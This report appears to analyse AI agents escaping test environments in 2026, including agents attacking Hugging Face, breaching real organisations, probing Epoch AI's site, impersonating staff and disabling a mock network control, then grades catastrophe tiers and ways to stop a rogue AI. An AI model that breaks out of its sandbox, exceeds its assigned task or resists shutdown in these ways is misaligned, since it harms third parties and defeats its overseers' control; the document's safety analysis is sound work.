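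The attack on Hugging Face clearly crossed OpenAI's boundary, but it takes more judgement to decide whether the technology was dangerous enough to make it a leak. The agents altered a private code repository at a company whose models and datasets many others use, and proposed a change that never went into service. With that access, they could plausibly have caused more than $1 billion in damage, so the attack counts as a leak and also deserves the label "potentially major".

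The events before and after it are harder to call leaks. In May, agents crossed the same boundary, but their actions are much weaker evidence that they were dangerous, so that episode is borderline. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used leftovers from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service, and from there reached part of its cloud systems. They opened connections that could have exposed some internal machines to the internet, but OpenAI does not report that they reached anyone else's systems, so this incident is a near miss.

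### Three companies and one testing contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to discover similar incidents. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests went back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

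Someone had configured the tests wrongly and left a route to the internet open, so these agents, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to defeat a barrier. They had also been told that the exercise was a simulation. They had permission to attack whatever they found on an imitation network, but the organisations they broke into were real, so they crossed the boundary even if they had no way of knowing it. Since the definition ignores the cause, these breaches count as leaks if the models were dangerous enough. The evidence that they were is strongest for Mythos 5, because malicious software that gets onto strangers' computers through a package can do damage on a very large scale.

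One of OpenAI's models had a similar accident. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), a configuration error at a contractor, Irregular, connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. The fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, which the model broke into and operated using credentials it found there. Irregular paused the tests and notified the people affected. This case is borderline because the boundary failed here too, but a break-in at one website is weak evidence that the model could do a billion dollars of damage.

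Meta's case is borderline for a different reason. The accidental internet access that The AZB described would by itself be a near miss. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among the companies whose agents reached the systems of real organisations, which would mean that Meta's agent crossed the boundary. But the article is a brief summary on a minor news site, so it is weak evidence.

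All of these cases may trace back to one contractor, Irregular. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that Irregular was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on imitation networks, some of which were connected to the internet. Centers writes for Blaze Media, a partisan conservative outlet, and is scornful of Irregular's account of the damage. But his description of the fault matches MINT Research's, and a shared contractor would explain why three rival companies reported the same kind of mistake within weeks of each other.

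### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Unlike the companies' disclosures, data from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) include a count of the times nothing went wrong. MINT Research reports that the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of the runs, about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The other five models took none.

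These runs are borderline cases. The agents had permission to be online, and their attempted attacks crossed the boundary only if they acted on somebody else's system rather than just preparing to. The runs are also a poor basis for counting leaks, because the total changes a good deal depending on whether they are entered as one experiment, ten runs or 19 actions. According to the headline of Cross's article, breaches hit ten organisations, but the article's summary lists five cases at companies plus the ten runs in AISI's study, which are not organisations.

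### Epoch AI and WorkOS

Two more cases followed in October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task, even with the model's built-in protections on. It asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, and repeatedly told them never to give up. FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch has not independently verified this, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

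On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website for administrators' passwords and the private records of its tests. Epoch's staff noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to. Within three hours, the hotline had received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and a decoy that staff had placed on the site had received more than 36,000 requests. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

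The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site and got around the barriers meant to keep them away from it. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents sent its site another 65,000 requests. In tests with no network, agents tried to switch off a mock control that blocked the connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

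Whether the agents' actions meet the definition depends on the day. On 23 October the agents crossed a boundary the testers had set. On 20 October they attacked a site whose owner had not agreed to the test, but it is less clear what limits Trajectory Labs had set. After 26 October Epoch had consented, so its site was no longer out of bounds. Even the 23 October episode is borderline, because the agents failed to get any private data out of a research organisation and so did not show that they could do harm on the scale the definition requires.

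Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes the other October case, which did not involve an AI company's laboratory. ARTEX, an AI tool that searches for security flaws, got out of a researcher's test environment and into WorkOS, an American technology company. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. By the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days later, the tool had finished copying customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and sales conversations. The researcher came forward with technical evidence and said that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible.

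The ARTEX incident is also borderline. ARTEX acted without authorisation from its user or WorkOS, and the definition can cover an agent that escapes from a customer. But it got in through an old internal application that WorkOS had left open to the internet with very weak protection, so the incident shows little about whether ARTEX could seriously damage a better-defended target.

### A warning, or faults in the tests?

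Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and added that it "might be the last one we get", stressing that this was her personal view. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, thought the reports should make every company rethink how it secures its agents.

METR's findings give this view a good deal of support. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the rest. METR judged that together they reached milestones no single agent could have reached. If future models are better at hacking and no more inclined to stay within their limits, the next group of agents to escape could do far more damage.

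Security specialists have tended to blame the tests. In TechRadar, an employee of the security company Forescout wrote that "the instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another", a problem that his field has dealt with for decades. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that only the attackers' speed and autonomy were new, not their moves, and recommends familiar remedies such as isolating the machines that run untrusted code. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously.

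The tests were unusual, and on one view the incidents therefore reveal little about how models behave in ordinary use. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. OpenAI had also switched off filters that METR thought would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though METR did not test whether they would have prevented the attack.

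AISI's runs are the best evidence that faulty tests were not the only cause. All seven models faced the same challenge, but only two took unsanctioned actions. A faulty test cannot explain that difference by itself, though some of it may come from ability, since a weaker model may fail to find anything to attack. The Epoch case is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The agents there had the model's normal protections switched on, but Trajectory Labs had deliberately given them an impossible goal and told them never to stop. Office workers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without realising it, but few are as insistent.

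The tests explain how the agents got out and much of why they tried, but not why hundreds of them carried on once they understood that they were attacking another company. According to OpenAI's report, the research model had trained during the weeks when agents had an improvised message board and unauthorised internet access. If it was rewarded for using both, the model may have learned its July behaviour from a fault in the May environment. Establishing this would take an inquiry in which independent researchers try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR has called for this kind of inquiry, according to The Decoder, and expects that a full one could take weeks or months.

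The dispute affects forecasts of future leaks. If faults in the tests are the main cause, better laboratories should make leaks rarer. But if the main cause is a tendency in the models, the models would still have it in ordinary use.

### Counting the incidents

A simple count gives 13 events. Three took place on or from OpenAI's own systems, counting the training runs in May as one. Three involved Anthropic's models, two were OpenAI's and Meta's accidents in outside tests, and one was AISI's experiment. Three others involved Epoch's website, and one involved WorkOS.

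The number of independent incidents is much smaller. OpenAI's three events involved the same research environment and, in part, the same weak point. If Centers is right about Irregular, five more involved a single contractor. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said the incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. That leaves five independent containment failures, one each at OpenAI, Irregular, AISI and Trajectory Labs, and one involving the researcher who was testing ARTEX. Only the failures at OpenAI and Irregular produced clear leaks.

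Even these five overlap. Mythos 5 appears in both the Anthropic and the AISI cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both the AISI and the Hugging Face cases. Trajectory Labs' agents, like OpenAI's, set up a message board in a shared software store and used it to exchange attack methods. Five is therefore a reasonable count of containment failures, but it overstates the amount of independent evidence about the models. It is also a minimum, since it includes only leaks that somebody noticed and made public. Many potential victims, unlike Hugging Face and Epoch, have no technical staff watching their systems closely.

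None of these incidents was a disaster. The reported harm consists of stolen data and credentials, misused accounts and repair costs, with no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

| Incident | Dates in 2026 | Who noticed, and when | Verdict | Disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs | May | An OpenAI team saw part of it around 26 May | Borderline: little evidence of danger | No |
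| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face within five days of the break-in; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Leak | No, but potentially major |
| Agents in OpenAI's own cloud | 19 July | OpenAI, the same day | Not a leak: near miss | No |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | Tests from April | Anthropic; disclosed on 30 July | Leak, most clearly for Mythos 5 | No |
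| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Disclosed by early August | Disclosed by OpenAI | Borderline: little evidence of danger | No |
| Meta's model in an external test | Disclosed by September | Disclosed by Meta | Borderline: accounts differ on what it reached | No |
| AISI's 122 runs | Reported by early August | Reported by AISI | Borderline: internet access was permitted | No |
| Epoch's website, before it consented | 20 and 23 October | Epoch, within hours on 20 October | Borderline: little evidence of danger | No |
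| Epoch's website, after it consented | From 26 October | Epoch knew in advance | Not a leak | No |
| ARTEX at WorkOS | 25–30 October | WorkOS, after five days | Borderline: little evidence of danger | No |

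## Setting the three severity tiers

None of the incidents of 2026 did enough damage to count as a disaster, so grading them required little more than checking the reported harm. Worse outcomes are harder to grade because their severity depends on both size (how many people they harm, and how badly) and permanence (whether humanity can ever recover what it lost).

Death toll and permanence can rank two catastrophes in opposite orders. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 17 million people and perhaps 100 million, but it left farms, factories and most governments standing. A coup that gave a small group unshakeable control of the whole world might kill only a few thousand people, thousands of times fewer than the pandemic, but every later generation would live under that group's rule, which a death count would not capture.

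### Bostrom's grid

The best-known attempt to separate the two is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity together give six categories, and Bostrom gives an example of each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
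| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or irreversibly cripples their lives, so life imprisonment is terminal for the prisoner. Only a harm that is both global and terminal is existential. Bostrom stressed that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. He counted a world war fought with conventional weapons and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either, though both would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

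He suggested that even a worldwide dark age could be endurable if it ended, but the 2002 grid does not show how long a harm lasts. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the grid by extending its scope axis through time. A "trans-generational" harm affects many generations, and a "pan-generational" one affects all or almost all future generations. The other axis runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces this version.

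This means that a disaster caused by a leak counts as recoverable if it ends, even if it lasts more than a century. That will seem perverse to anyone who imagines living through it. But setting any limit after which a disaster counts as permanent, such as 50 years, would put a society that rebuilt in year 51 in the same tier as one that never could. It is better to keep "unrecoverable" for losses that never end, and to record the length of a recoverable disaster separately.

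### What counts as a permanent loss

Bostrom's 2002 paper also sorted existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth. The other three classes rely on the idea of "posthumanity", a future stage at which technology has taken people or their descendants far beyond present human abilities. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never reach that stage. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and permanently loses the things people value.

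This makes the classification depend on a contested idea of what the future should hold. Under a literal reading, a free and prosperous humanity that could never become posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster. *Extinction of the human species* reports an objection from Cremer and Kemp, who argue that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism and that most people would probably not share it.

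In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) proposed a split that relies less on posthumanity. He distinguished three futures that humanity could get locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world whose civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). He described the last two more fully in an interview with Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog. In the collapse, a catastrophe ruins the environment so thoroughly that people live as foragers forever. In the dystopia, which he called "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and nobody can ever escape it.

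The tier of unrecoverable catastrophe covers both collapse and dystopia, because in both cases people survive and the loss is permanent. An analyst should still note whether an outcome is a collapse or a dystopia, because the obstacle to recovery differs. After a collapse, people are free to rebuild but lack the means. People in a dystopia may have working power stations and laboratories but no way to change who is in charge.

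A leak belongs in this tier if humanity never regains its freedom or its prospects, and both terms need a test. Humanity has its freedom if people can replace whoever or whatever governs them, including an AI system. It has its prospects if it can build a society at least as capable as the one before the leak. Permanently losing either is enough. These tests don't require anyone to become posthuman, so Cremer and Kemp's objection is much weaker against them. Applying them still takes some judgement, because people can disagree about how free the world was before the leak.

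Grey and Segerie describe two unusual futures that show how the tests apply. In one, AI systems do everything better than people, who live in safety and comfort but lose their sense of purpose. This is not an unrecoverable catastrophe if people could still decide to live differently. In the other, the future contains far more suffering than all of history so far, possibly among artificial minds. If humans survive but can never stop the suffering, this outcome belongs in the middle tier, although many people would think it worse than extinction. The tiers rank outcomes by how much of humanity's future is left, which usually, but not always, matches how bad they are.

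### Degrees of loss of control

A scale made for AI looks like a natural alternative. In the Loss of Control Playbook, Stix and colleagues sorted harmful events into three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict loss of control" is as severe and permanent as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

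They reached these degrees by reading 130 works on AI risk and related subjects. Forty scenarios in these works met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, but only 12 gave enough detail for the team to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, well above the $1.4 billion that separates deviation from bounded loss of control. The team therefore inferred that writers do not use "loss of control" for minor failures of the kind AI systems already have.

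The team plotted each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the harm while it is under way, not how permanent the harm is. The playbook compares this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, whereas recovery is standing the fallen ones up again. A computer worm that engineers cannot stop for a month may do damage that they repair in two months, while an act of sabotage that is over in a second could destroy something irreplaceable.

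The graph also cannot show the two dimensions coming apart. The team found persistence too difficult to price on its own, so it used the same dollar figure for both axes, and every scenario therefore lies on one diagonal line. The playbook acknowledges that the two are not always equivalent and invites better methods. Its score is

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

which gives extinction, priced at $550 trillion, a score of 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. A disaster that cost $55 trillion would score 93, close to extinction, even if the world had fully recovered a generation later. A bloodless and permanent seizure of power that left the economy running might score very little.

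Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because its effects were too uncertain to quantify, so their strict loss of control category contains only extinctions. Their bounded loss of control category corresponds roughly to a recoverable disaster. They have no category in between for a leak that gave someone permanent control.

Another scale grades events by how well governments cope with them. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts with emergencies and disasters, which set off local and regional responses. A catastrophe calls for the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Officials can apply this scale early in a crisis, before anyone knows the death toll.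 But because it measures the response as much as the harm, the same leak could be a disaster in a well-run country and a catastrophe in a badly run one.

### How much "catastrophic" covers

Published numerical thresholds differ enormously, so choosing one doesn't avoid these judgements. The table compares several. Stix and colleagues report the American risk assessment and the federal definition. *Extinction of the human species* gives the thresholds of Bostrom and Ćirković, who edited a 2011 book on global catastrophes, and of the Global Challenges Foundation. It also describes a survey of 2,778 people who had published AI research.

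| Source | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US Strategic National Risk Assessment, 2011 | National-level event | $100 million in direct losses from, for example, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure; $1 billion from a cyberattack on data |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage |
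| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of humanity affected, with eventual recovery |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Global catastrophe | 10% of humanity |
| US federal law | Global catastrophic risk | No number: significant harm to civilisation, or a setback to it, at the global scale |
| Survey of AI researchers | None | No number: human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome" |

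Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 victims in the Californian law. The word "catastrophic" therefore covers more than seven orders of magnitude. In money, the gap between the state laws and Bostrom and Ćirković is smaller, at four orders of magnitude.

The thresholds also imply different ratios of dollars to deaths. The state laws pair 50 victims with $1 billion, or $20 million per victim. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures come to $1 million per death, and the playbook's dollar figure for extinction comes to less than $70,000 for each person alive. Because these ratios differ, an analyst who ranks outcomes by cost can get a different order from one who ranks them by deaths, though nobody meant the ratios as the price of a life.

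The 1918 pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it was a global catastrophe if the threshold is 10 million deaths, but not if it is the death of 10% of humanity. Grey and Segerie still list it as a catastrophe, which fits their threshold only because they count people affected as well as people killed.

None of these numbers separates recoverable from unrecoverable disasters, because that distinction doesn't depend on size. A minimum is still useful for excluding small incidents, and the simplest choice is the threshold for a "major" leak, which comes from SB 53. The recoverable disaster tier then ranges from a bad train crash to the death of most people on Earth. That is too wide for most purposes, so the grade should include the rough number of deaths, for instance "recoverable disaster, thousands dead". Readers can then check whether the death toll reaches the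 10 million or 10% used to define a global catastrophe.

### Nested and exclusive tiers

Two analysts who agree on these definitions can still report different numbers, because tiers can be nested or exclusive. A nested tier includes all worse outcomes, since every extinction is also unrecoverable and every unrecoverable outcome is also at least a disaster. With exclusive tiers, each outcome belongs to only one tier. Here, "recoverable disaster", "unrecoverable catastrophe" and "extinction" are exclusive, while "existential catastrophe" is nested, since it includes extinction.

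Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 leaks occur. Of these, 900 do no serious harm and 100 lead to a disaster or worse. Ten of those 100 outcomes are permanent, and four of the ten are extinction.

| Outcome | Nested: this bad or worse | Exclusive: this tier only |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 100 | 90 |
| Unrecoverable | 10 | 6 |
| Extinction | 4 | 4 |
| Total if added | 114 | 100 |

Only the exclusive column can be added up. Adding the nested column gives 114 disasters instead of 100, because it counts the six permanent outcomes with survivors twice and the four extinctions three times. The error is proportionally larger for existential catastrophes, the outcomes people worry about most, where adding 10 and 4 gives 14 instead of 10, which is 40% too many.

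A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that "unrecoverable: 6" includes extinction. They would then put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.6% instead of 1%. If they also subtracted the four extinctions to find the cases with survivors, they would count two instead of six.

Published work can lead readers into both errors. *Extinction of the human species* defines existential risk broadly but then treats it as interchangeable with extinction risk, because the review covers only scenarios that could lead to extinction. The survey's phrase "extinction or an equivalently bad outcome" includes extinction in a broader category and gives readers no way to separate the two parts. A researcher who answered 10%, for example, might have been thinking almost entirely of permanent dictatorship.

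Comparing the probabilities can sometimes show whether the tiers are nested or exclusive. Nested probabilities can't rise as the outcomes get worse, so if extinction is given a higher probability than "unrecoverable", either the tiers are exclusive or the figures are mistaken. If the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse, the tiers could be nested or exclusive, and only the author's wording can settle which.

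Under exclusive counting, a disaster that grows should also count as one outcome, at the worst tier it reaches. If a leak causes a recoverable blackout and the blackout leads to a war from which nobody recovers, the analyst should count only the unrecoverable outcome. Such sequences matter because a civilisation recovering from one catastrophe may be too weak to deal with the next. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that such combinations are a more realistic route to extinction than most single threats.

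### Parfit's argument for a separate extinction tier

Unrecoverable catastrophe and extinction have separate tiers even though both are permanent. The main argument for separating them comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

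Parfit's argument is about what follows each war. After the first, about 1% of humanity survives, which today would be some 80 million people, and they could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so most of human history could still be ahead, and the second war destroys all of it. If only deaths counted, Parfit would be wrong, because the step from peace to the first war kills 99 times as many people as the step from the first war to the second.

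The future dominates because so many people could live in it. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. If we assume, for illustration, a modest 10 million births a year, 10 trillion people would live in that time, more than a thousand times the number alive now. Besides adding up happy lives, Parfit pointed to what later generations might achieve in science, art and moral progress, which would matter even to someone who dislikes that kind of sum.

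Parfit's argument depends on the survivors of the first war being able to rebuild. If they and their descendants could only ever live as foragers, both wars would destroy most of what he valued, and the difference between them would shrink. So his reasoning supports a sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable outcomes more directly than one between collapse and extinction. Collapse still differs from extinction because people go on living, and their lives may be well worth having.

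#### Objections about future people

How much that difference matters depends on whether it is good to bring people into existence. A review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books calls Ord's case for caring about the far future incomplete. It notes that, when he was younger, he sometimes took comfort in thinking that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, because people who never exist cannot suffer. Someone who holds this view can agree that killing eight billion people would be horrific but deny that the loss of trillions who would never be born makes it any worse. On that view, the second war is only slightly worse than the first.

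A related view, which philosophers call the asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* (Aird, 2021) argues that people who hold this view may see little reason to prevent a collapse either, if they think life afterwards would still be worth living. On the same view, a permanent and miserable dystopia is far worse than extinction because it would keep producing bad lives. These disagreements change how much weight each tier deserves, and even the order of the tiers. They are also a good reason to keep the tiers separate, because a reader who rejects Parfit's conclusion can reweigh two separate probabilities but not a combined one.

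#### Objections about people alive now

Other critics worry that harms below the top tiers are neglected. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, accuses Bostrom of keeping too closely to his own criteria for what is truly existential, and finds a "stunning lack of attention" in the field to research on genocide. Bostrom's grid gives the complaint some basis, since it classes the annihilation of a people as terminal but only local. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population. The label "recoverable disaster" would hide the fact that many of those peoples did not recover, even though humanity as a whole did, so grades should indicate when an outcome is permanent for a particular group.

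Treating extinction as thousands of times worse than anything else is also politically dangerous, because a government could use a small chance of it to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Bostrom himself has raised this problem, as have Cremer and Kemp. The objection is to how people might use the top tier, so it calls for particular care with the probabilities, but it doesn't show that extinction and collapse are the same event.

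#### Could another species replace us?

Some people argue that human extinction might not be permanent in the sense that matters, because another intelligent species could evolve. Bostrom's 2002 definition allows for this, because it refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of humans specifically.

One rough calculation makes a successor look almost certain. It starts from the 66 million years between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the present. It then doubles that figure, on the assumption that another catastrophe of the same kind is as likely to come first as a new intelligent species is. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 132 million years, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion, the chance that no intelligent species appears is

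e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%.

The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the Earth stays suitable for complex life for only 500 million years, the chance of no successor rises to about 2%, and with 100 million years it is 47%. The average comes from a single case, which is biased because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to do the calculation. Human intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident that is very unlikely to happen again. Humans would also have used up the richest ores and much of the coal and oil, and a new species might not care about anything that humans valued.

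Extinction through AI adds a further difficulty, because a system able to kill every human might still be running afterwards and could prevent a successor from arising or become the successor itself. People dispute whether such a system would be a worthy heir, but the answer doesn't affect the grading. The tier records the death of all humans, and a replacement millions of years later would not undo those deaths.

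A separate extinction tier also helps with forecasting, whatever one thinks about future people. Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because humans live in many different environments and can respond to a threat. *Extinction of the human species* calls it "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes combined. A route that leads easily to collapse or dictatorship may have almost no chance of killing the last survivors, so a single forecast covering both outcomes will be wrong about at least one.

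### Grading an outcome

The following procedure puts permanence before size, so that a huge death toll or a small one does not decide the tier.

1. Describe the final state the leak led to, including later events that it caused.
2. Ask whether enough people survive to sustain themselves and have children. If not, the outcome is extinction, even if a few scattered survivors are still alive.
3. If enough people survive, ask whether humanity can regain its freedom and its prospects. If it can never regain one of them, the outcome is an unrecoverable catastrophe. Note whether it is a collapse or a dystopia.
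4. If it can regain both, check the size. More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, makes it a recoverable disaster. Anything less is an incident.
5. Record the rough number of deaths, how long recovery takes, and any group for which the loss is permanent.
6. If the answer to the second or third step is uncertain, divide the probability among the tiers.

The last step is necessary because nobody can observe that something will never happen. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe "ex post", by how the future actually turns out, or "ex ante", by how much an event damages humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose a leak gives a dictator a 90% chance of ruling the world forever, and he is overthrown a century later. No existential catastrophe has occurred under an ex post definition, but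 the leak itself may count as one under an ex ante definition. The procedure defines the tiers ex post and expresses the danger at the time as a probability, which avoids classifying an event as permanent after it has ended.

Three hypothetical leaks show how this works.

In the first, thieves copy the weights of a model that is very good at biology, and a terrorist group uses the copy to design a virus. It kills 400 million people in two years, about 5% of humanity, and several governments fall. Then vaccines arrive, trade resumes, and 20 years later the world is as capable and as free as it was before. This is a recoverable disaster. It exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold many times over and would be the deadliest event in history, but the death toll doesn't move it up a tier.

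In the second case, an agent escapes from a test and spends two years gaining control of power grids, payment systems and automated weapons. When engineers try to shut it down, 40 people die. Afterwards everyone has food, housing and medicine, but nobody can change a law without the agent's consent, and the agent has made sure that this is permanent. This is an unrecoverable catastrophe, specifically a dystopia. The death toll is below even the threshold in SB 53, so an analyst who looked at deaths first could have dismissed the case as an incident.

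In the third case, an agent gets into a military warning network and creates false signs of an attack, and Russia and the United States fight a nuclear war. Estimates of the death toll differ. *Extinction of the human species* cites one team that estimates more than five billion deaths, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and another that expects much less soot and a milder outcome. According to the review, such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Under the worse estimate, about three billion people survive, and it is uncertain whether their descendants can rebuild. An analyst might assign 94% to recoverable disaster, 5% to unrecoverable catastrophe and 1% to extinction (the figures are invented), which makes the chance of existential catastrophe 6%. Grading the whole case as unrecoverable because most of humanity died would confuse the size of the loss with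 its permanence. If the analyst graded it only by its most likely tier, that 6% would be treated as zero.

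## Judging whether a leak could be reversed

A disaster is recoverable only if people can still notice the leak, stop the system, recall or disable the copies, repair the damage and, in the worst cases, rebuild society. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a similar sequence for AI systems that no one controls any longer. That sequence closely matches the routine that computer security teams follow after a break-in. A failure at one stage makes the later ones harder, and recovery tends to fail at different stages for running agents, copied weights and leaked know-how.

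Undoing a leak is different from recovering from it. Nobody can take back the LLaMA weights that spread in 2023, but society has nothing to recover from. Engineers might also delete every copy of a system too late, after it had helped a dictator secure permanent power. Deleting copies therefore matters only as far as it helps people regain control and rebuild.

### Noticing the leak

A running agent is the easiest of the three to notice, because its actions leave traces in network traffic, security logs and bills for computing time. But OpenAI took eleven days to detect its agents' escape in July 2026, and a more capable agent could hide better. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers'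 own monitoring, with few independent checks. They also warned that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

Defenders who notice an attack still have to work out who or what is behind it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) identified this as a key need in *Infinite Potential*, a report on four runs of a crisis exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials. Until officials know the answer, they can't tell whether to arrest a hacker, confront a foreign government or switch off an AI system. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

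Copied weights are harder to notice because the developer still has the original files. The first sign of a careful theft may be an attack that uses the copy. Leaked know-how may leave no trace. If a rival suddenly makes progress, outsiders can't easily tell whether its staff stole a method or worked it out themselves.

### Stopping the system

A developer can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI eventually did, but an agent on other people's machines is much harder to stop. Gruetzemacher suggests targeting the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that such an agent needs to keep operating. He grades the possible measures in three classes.

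- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by cutting off networks or whole regions of a cloud service.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply over a wide area.

He argues that officials should use a class of measures only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. This rule is sensible, but it encourages delay, because the harm is still small and uncertain when a shutdown would work best. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would require very strong evidence first. Gathering that evidence could take longer than the agent needs to spread.

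Automatic measures avoid some of this delay. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, and compares them to the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Automatic measures can trigger early because they are easy to reset. If a system actively resists, he thinks people should instead escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

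The best opportunity to reverse a leak comes soon after the escape, while even a capable agent still depends on a few identifiable computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme options for a system that has already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult. Vermeer is also unsure whether one of the proposed tools could compete effectively with the rogue system for computing power.

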